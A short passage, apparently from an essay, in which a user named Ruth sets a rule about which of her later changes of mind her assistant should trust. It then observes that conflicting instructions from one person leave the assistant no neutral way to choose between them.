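Ruth could make part of the decision herself. On Tuesday she could tell the assistant that she will trust a change of mind that follows a visit to her father or a day with the new team, but not one that comes late at night after another long chat. The assistant could then remind her of this rule on Friday before it drafts anything. If she replies that she no longer agrees with it, the assistant, like Alice's, will have two conflicting instructions from the same person and no neutral way to choose between them.
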